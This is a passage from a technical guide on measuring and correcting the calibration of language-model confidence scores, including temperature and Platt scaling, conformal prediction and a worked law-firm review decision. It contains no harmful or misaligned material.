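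A low ECE can also come from scores that hardly vary. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, adjusted models' confidence with functions fitted on marked examples, and the ECE often fell from above 0.40 to below 0.03. Many of the adjusted scores were in a narrow range near the overall accuracy. They recommend the Brier score as a warning, but in their results it usually improved too. It is more informative to compare the Brier score with $p(1-p)$, the value for a constant confidence equal to the accuracy $p$, and to report AUROC beside it.

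### A checklist for reading a calibration claim

- How many questions were there, and how many answers passed the threshold? Put the numbers into the formula for the chance ECE. A claim of under 1% errors needs about 300 accepted answers with none wrong.
- Does the result hold with five bins and with fifteen?
- Who checked the answer key, and when? On a public exam set with an unchecked key, a gap of a few points may come from the key.
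- What happened when experts disagreed?
- How accurate was the model in each domain? If accuracy differs, look for a comparison at equal difficulty.
- Could the model have seen the questions? Look for results on new ones.
- If a language model marked the answers, how many of its verdicts did a doctor or lawyer check, and how many of those concerned wrong answers?
- How many replies did the testers leave out?
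- Are there separate results, with the direction of the error, for the kind of question you will ask?
- Do the scores vary enough to separate right answers from wrong ones? An ECE without an AUROC or a plot of the scores cannot tell you.

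## Correcting the score with local cases and deciding on use

If a model's confidence scores are too high or too low on local questions, the tester can often correct them without changing the model. The simplest correction needs only an estimate of the model's local accuracy. Others need dozens to thousands of marked cases, which are local questions for which an expert has recorded whether the model's answer is right.

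### Adjusting for a change in accuracy

The odds that an answer is right are $p/(1-p)$, so a confidence of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. If the model's base accuracy is $a_s$ in the source domain and $a_t$ in the target domain, the corrected score $p'$ is given by

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{a_t/(1-a_t)}{a_s/(1-a_s)}$$

Suppose a model gets 30% of hard trivia questions right and 80% of a clinic's questions. The odds of a right answer are 0.43 and 4, a ratio of 9.33. The correction multiplies a score's odds by that ratio, so a score of 0.5, which has odds of 1, becomes 0.90. If the two accuracies were swapped, 0.5 would become 0.10.

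The formula follows from Bayes' rule if the original scores are calibrated in the source domain and the distribution of scores is the same in both domains for right answers, and also for wrong answers. For example, if 20% of wrong trivia answers score above 0.9, then 20% of wrong medical answers must too.

Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, use the same correction when a disease is more common in one population than another. They consider the assumption reasonable in many clinical settings because a disease causes its symptoms, so pneumonia looks much the same where it is rare. The assumption is less natural for a language model's confidence, because being right does not cause a score the way pneumonia causes a cough. For example, a model might assign low confidence to its wrong answers about trivia but very high confidence to its wrong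 answers about statutes.

The correction also fails if only the mix of easy and hard questions changes. *Shift Happens* (2021) distinguishes this change, called covariate shift, from the kind the formula handles. Suppose half of the source answers score 0.9 and half score 0.5, and both scores are accurate, so the base accuracy is 0.7. In the clinic, 90% of answers score 0.9 and the rest score 0.5. Both scores are still accurate, so the base accuracy is 0.86. The scores need no correction, but the formula would raise 0.5 to 0.72.

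A tester should therefore check whether the average score has changed along with accuracy before using the formula. It also helps to compare the average score of wrong answers in the two domains, and do the same for right answers. With 100 marked cases and 80% accuracy, only 20 answers are wrong, so this comparison will reveal only large differences. The accuracy estimate is also uncertain by about 0.08 either way, so the corrected score in the first example could be anywhere from 0.86 to 0.94.

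### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Changing the odds by the same factor everywhere cannot fix a model whose high scores are too high and whose low scores are too low. Temperature scaling can. It divides the logarithm of the odds, called the logit, by a number $T$. Platt scaling multiplies the logit by $a$ and adds $b$. With $\sigma$ as the function that turns a logit back into a probability, the formulas are

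$$p' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(p)}{T}\right) \qquad\text{and}\qquad p' = \sigma\bigl(a\,\text{logit}(p) + b\bigr)$$

With $T = 2$, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and 0.99 becomes 0.91. A $T$ below 1 instead pushes scores towards 0 or 1. The base-accuracy correction is Platt scaling with $a = 1$ and $b$ equal to the logarithm of the ratio of the two odds.

Software fits either method by trying different values on the marked cases and keeping those with the lowest log loss. This loss is a penalty of $-\ln p'$ for each right answer and $-\ln(1-p')$ for each wrong one. Some researchers minimise the expected calibration error (ECE) instead, but the result then depends on the choice of bins. A stated confidence of exactly 1 has an infinite logit, so the tester has to cap the scores, for example at 0.999, and should report the cap.

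Temperature scaling leaves 0.5 at 0.5, so it can't bring a score of 0.9 down to 0.4, even if only 40% of such answers are right. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), the best temperature for one model on MedQA, the set of medical exam questions, was about 48, which squeezed stated confidences between 0.5 and 1 into the range 0.50 to 0.62. A review threshold of 0.9 would then send every answer to a person.

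Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy doesn't fall as the score rises. The software sorts the marked answers by score and gives each a value of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Whenever a lower-scored answer has a higher value than the next one, the software replaces both values with their average, and it repeats this until the values never fall. For example, outcomes of 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 become 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The two highest-scored answers get a confidence of 1 based on just two cases, so the method needs many more cases.

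Temperature scaling fits one number and can help even when there are very few cases. Platt scaling fits two numbers and needs both right and wrong answers. Sixteen cases from a model that is 90% accurate will probably include only one or two errors, so 100 to 200 cases would be a more sensible minimum. Isotonic regression probably needs at least several hundred.

None of these methods can repair poor discrimination, because they keep the order of the scores (isotonic regression can at most create ties). Suppose 15 of a firm's 100 highest-scored answers are wrong. Temperature or Platt scaling leaves the same 100 answers at the top, with the same 15 wrong. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), the fitted Platt slope $a$ was positive for all 22 combinations of model and task, so scaling never changed which answers ranked highest.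 The firm does get scores that are closer to the true accuracy, and it may learn from them that the top 100 answers are not good enough.

#### Fitting a temperature without marked cases

In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose a way to choose the temperature using unmarked questions. Chat models start as pre-trained models, which learn only to continue text. Developers then train them further to follow instructions, which tends to make them overconfident. Luo and colleagues therefore choose the temperature that brings the chat model's option probabilities closest to those of a pre-trained model.

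The method uses only the questions on which the two models choose the same answer. When the models disagree, the pre-trained model's confidence refers to a different answer, and matching it would make the temperature far too high. On the medical exam questions in MedMCQA, the method lowered GPT-4o's ECE from 0.212 to 0.070, with the much smaller Gemma-3-12B as the pre-trained model.

The method needs token probabilities and assumes that the pre-trained model is well calibrated on the local questions, which the tester can't check without marked cases. The method is a reasonable starting point for a clinic that has no marked cases yet, but it does not replace a local test.

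### Correcting each specialty or type of law separately

A correction fitted to all cases together doesn't remove errors that cancel out across groups. In an example from Manggala and colleagues, a confidence of 0.8 is accurate overall, but answers with that score are right 65% of the time in one group and 95% in the other. Their method, QA-calibration (2024), sorts questions and answers into groups with similar content. Within each group, it puts the scores into bins and replaces each score with the share of right answers in its bin.

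Correcting the scores separately for each group can also improve discrimination, which a single scaling formula can't do. Suppose two groups have 100 answers each, all scored 0.8, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. If 65% of the answers are right in one group and 95% in the other, changing the scores to 0.65 and 0.95 raises the AUROC to 0.73, because the scores now reflect that one group is easier. They still can't separate right from wrong answers within a group.

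The method needs a lot of data. Manggala and colleagues recommend about 300 marked cases per bin, out of 1,000 in total, to guarantee that no bin is off by more than 0.1. The error in a typical bin of 300 would be less than 0.05. But few hospitals will have 300 marked cases for each specialty, let alone for each bin.

For smaller groups, a version of Platt scaling gives each group its own slope and intercept but pulls these towards the overall values. A specialty with 15 marked cases then gets nearly the general correction, while one with 500 gets mostly its own. In one comparison on exam questions, the average calibration error within groups was 0.64 for the model's stated confidence, 0.26 after ordinary Platt scaling and 0.15 with this method. Software grouped the questions by wording, not by real medical specialty, and another language model judged whether the answers were right.

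Groups can also overlap. A question about a child's heart drug belongs to paediatrics, cardiology and prescribing. Multicalibration requires the score to be accurate in all three groups. The usual algorithm finds the combination of group and score with the largest gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers affected. It replaces that score with the accuracy observed for those answers, then repeats until all the remaining gaps are small.

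Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, added groups based on the model's written reasoning. A second language model answered ten yes/no questions about each piece of reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or corrected an earlier claim. These groups revealed errors that grouping by topic had hidden. Among computer security answers scored between 0.7 and 0.8, average confidence (76%) nearly matched accuracy (75%), but when the reasoning had treated several answers as plausible, only 50% were right, compared with 91% of the rest.

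Qwen3-8B's Brier score on the MMLU exam questions fell from 0.233 to 0.137 with one correction for all answers, to 0.127 with corrections by topic, and to 0.112 with corrections by both topic and reasoning. Most of the improvement came from the single correction, so a clinic with a few hundred cases may lose little by starting there. Correcting by reasoning requires a provider that shows the model's reasoning.

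### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses the model's probabilities to build prediction sets, the short lists of options that Testoni and Calixto tested on medical questions. It does not correct the score. For example, a clinic with 99 marked multiple-choice cases might want lists that include the right diagnosis 90% of the time.

1. For each case, subtract the probability that the model gave to the right diagnosis from 1. A large result means that the model was surprised by the truth.
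2. Sort the 99 results from smallest to largest and take number 90, because 90% of 99 + 1 is 90. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For a new patient, list every diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − 0.85 = 0.15.

If the model gives appendicitis 0.62, gastroenteritis 0.21, an ovarian cyst 0.12 and a kidney stone 0.05, the list contains appendicitis and gastroenteritis.

The guarantee needs no assumption about the quality of the model. If the new case comes from the same pool as the other 99, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted order. The chance that it is among the lowest 90 is therefore 90%, and in that case the right diagnosis is on the list. In general, with $n$ cases and an accepted failure rate $\alpha$, the tester takes the result at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, and

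$$P(\text{right answer in the set}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

A poor model satisfies this with long lists, so the length of the lists shows how useful the model is.

The 90% is an average over possible sets of 99 cases. The rate for the clinic's own set will usually be between 83% and 95%, and a larger set would narrow this range. The guarantee also applies to all lists taken together, not to single-diagnosis lists on their own. A clinic that wants to accept single-diagnosis lists without review has to measure how often they are right.

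The guarantee no longer holds when local cases differ from the calibration cases. Suppose 90% of the calibration cases are routine and 10% are rare diseases, and the lists contain the right diagnosis for 95% of the routine cases and 45% of the rare ones. The lists then contain the right diagnosis for 90% of all calibration cases, as guaranteed. At a specialist hospital where half of the patients have rare diseases, the same lists would contain it only 70% of the time, and the drop would not be visible from the lists themselves. The hospital would need marked cases of its own to change the cut-off of 0.15. The guarantee also assumes that the right answer is among the options as often as it was in the calibration cases.

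### Borrowing a correction from another task

Marked cases are expensive, so a firm might want to use a correction that someone else fitted on other questions, especially if the model is about as accurate on those questions as on the firm's own cases. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested whether this is safe. It used language models as judges. Each judge read a question, a reference answer and another model's answer, then stated the probability that the other model's answer was right.

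The questions came from eight domains, including mathematics, computer programming, reading comprehension and exam questions, with 40 from each. Afrin and Shihab fitted each correction on 24 questions from one domain and tested it on 24 from another. They ran 1,176 of these transfers, using thirteen judges and two models that supplied the answers. The table shows the main results, from 448 transfers with eight small judges. The last column is the share of transfers in which the correction made the Brier score worse.

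| Correction | Change in Brier score | ECE | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.393 | |
| Temperature, fitted on one other domain | −0.147 | 0.281 | 13% |
| Temperature, fitted on all seven other domains | −0.163 | 0.271 | 17% |
| Platt scaling, fitted on one other domain | −0.052 | 0.371 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression, fitted on one other domain | −0.078 | 0.349 | 33% |
| Platt scaling plus an adjustment for base accuracy, estimated without marked cases | +0.023 | 0.439 | 49% |
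| Temperature, fitted on 16 cases from the target domain | −0.171 | 0.254 | 9% |
| Platt scaling, fitted on 16 cases from the target domain | −0.136 | 0.257 | 12% |

A temperature fitted on 16 local cases did better than any borrowed correction. Platt scaling fitted on the same 16 cases did much better than borrowed Platt scaling, but it improved the Brier score slightly less than a borrowed temperature did. The more flexible methods transferred worse than temperature scaling, probably because they fitted peculiarities of the source domain. The adjustment for base accuracy did the most harm, although it worked in simulations that met its assumption. An ECE of 0.25 is still far too high for most uses, but with only 24 test questions in four bins, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.15.

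The difference in accuracy between domains barely predicted whether Platt scaling would help. Its correlation with the change in Brier score was 0.25, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and only 0.09 when a different model supplied the answers. Afrin and Shihab explain why with an example in which half of the answers in each domain score 0.25 and half score 0.75. In the source domain, 25% of the low-scored answers and 75% of the high-scored ones are right, so the scores are perfectly calibrated. In the other domain, those percentages are reversed, so every score is off by 0.5 even though accuracy is 50% in both domains.

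They also built a statistical test that uses the accuracy gap to detect unsafe transfers. In simulations, it detected none with 256 marked cases and only 13% with 1,024. A tester with that many cases would do better to use them to fit a local correction.

Borrowed corrections may be riskier for better models, though the evidence for this comes from only one model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest judge, borrowed Platt scaling worsened the Brier score by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling with 16 local cases improved it by 0.052. None of the domains was specifically medical or legal, and the judges were given a reference answer, which a model answering a patient's question wouldn't have.

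Fedorova and colleagues also tested corrections fitted on one question set and applied to another. Qwen3-8B got 21% right on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, and a correction fitted there worsened the model's Brier score on MMLU from 0.233 to 0.439. A correction fitted on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of exam questions similar to MMLU's, improved the score to 0.142, almost as good as with a correction fitted on MMLU itself. A large difference in accuracy between two question sets is therefore a good reason to distrust a borrowed correction, which may still fail when the difference is small.

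The closest medical evidence is about software that reads chest X-rays. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026), temperatures fitted on one collection of X-rays did not consistently lower the ECE on another. The fitted temperatures were below 1, so they pushed all scores towards the extremes and made the software more confident in its wrong predictions.

### A worked decision

The numbers in this example are invented. A law firm wants a model to answer standard questions about contracts, such as whether a contract caps the supplier's liability. A senior lawyer's check costs 1 unit and catches every error. An unnoticed error costs 10 units in a supply contract and 50 in a loan agreement, so the confidence threshold for review is 0.9 for supply contracts and 0.98 for loan agreements.

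The firm collects 400 questions, each from a different contract, and two lawyers agree on the answers without seeing the model's. It uses the 200 older questions to fit a correction and the 200 newer ones to test it, because the firm will use the model on future contracts. Before the test, the partners write down that they will accept answers without review only where the whole 95% interval for the error rate is below the break-even rate, which is 10% for supply contracts and 2% for loans.

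The model outputs only four different scores. On the older cases, its average confidence is 0.93 and its accuracy is 0.84. Platt scaling gives $a = 0.86$ and $b = -0.77$.

| Stated confidence | Corrected score | Right, 200 older cases | Right, 200 newer cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 77 of 80 | 78 of 82 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 51 of 60 | 47 of 56 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 30 of 40 | 33 of 42 |
| 0.70 | 0.49 | 10 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

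On the newer cases, the correction lowers the ECE from 0.096 to 0.018. Only answers with a stated confidence of 0.99 now pass the threshold for supply contracts, and no answer passes the threshold for loans. Of the 82 newer answers with a stated confidence of 0.99, 60 are about supply contracts and 22 are about loans.

| Policy on the 200 newer cases | Accepted | Wrong among accepted (95% interval) | Sent for review (95% interval) | Total cost |
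|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 0 | | 100% | 200 |
| Accept all answers stated at 0.99 | 82 | 4, or 4.9% (1.3% to 12.0%) | 59% (52% to 66%) | 278 |
| Accept them for supply contracts only | 60 | 1, or 1.7% (0.04% to 8.9%) | 70% (63% to 76%) | 150 |

Without the correction, the firm would have accepted all 180 answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.9, including 22 that were wrong. Even if each error had cost only 10 units, the total cost would have been 240 units, more than if the firm had not used the scores at all.

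The firm should restrict the model. It accepts the model's answers about supply contracts when the stated confidence is 0.99 and sends everything else to a lawyer. Three of the 22 loan answers were wrong, which could be chance, but the firm had already ruled out accepting loan answers because of the cost of an error.

The best estimate of the saving is 50 units per 200 contracts, but if the real error rate were 8.9%, the top of the interval, the cost would be about 194 units and the saving would almost disappear. If the firm had found four errors among the 60 supply contracts instead of one, the interval would have reached 16%, and the firm would have had to keep checking everything under its own rule while it collected more cases.

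If only 85% of the answers with a stated confidence of 0.99 had been right, no score would have passed the threshold after correction. The firm should then not let the score replace any check, though it could still use the order of the scores to decide which contracts to read first.

### When to test again

A new version of the model requires a new test. The firm can reuse the same 400 questions if they have stayed private, and its lawyers only need to mark the answers that have changed. A change to the prompt, the sampling settings or the search tool also requires a new test. When Afrin and Shihab reworded their request for a confidence score without changing its meaning, the share of replies without a readable score ranged from 2% to 11%.

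A new guideline or statute affects only some questions, but on those the model may confidently repeat the old rule. From the day the change takes effect, the hospital or firm should send all questions on that subject for review until it has updated the answer key and tested the model on new cases. The old marked cases on that subject are no longer suitable for fitting a correction.

When a tool's users or subject matter change, the correction needs new marked cases because the old one was fitted to different questions. If a hospital tests a tool with its doctors and then opens it to patients, the questions will leave out more facts and rest on more false assumptions. A firm that tested a tool on commercial contracts also needs new marked cases when it starts using the tool for tenancy agreements.

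The provider may update the model without telling the firm, or the mix of cases may gradually change, so the firm should keep checking a random sample of accepted answers. One workable rule is to stop accepting answers without review if five or more of the last 100 sampled answers are wrong. If the true error rate is 2%, a given batch of 100 has about a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm. If the rate has risen to 10%, the rule has about a 98% chance of catching it.
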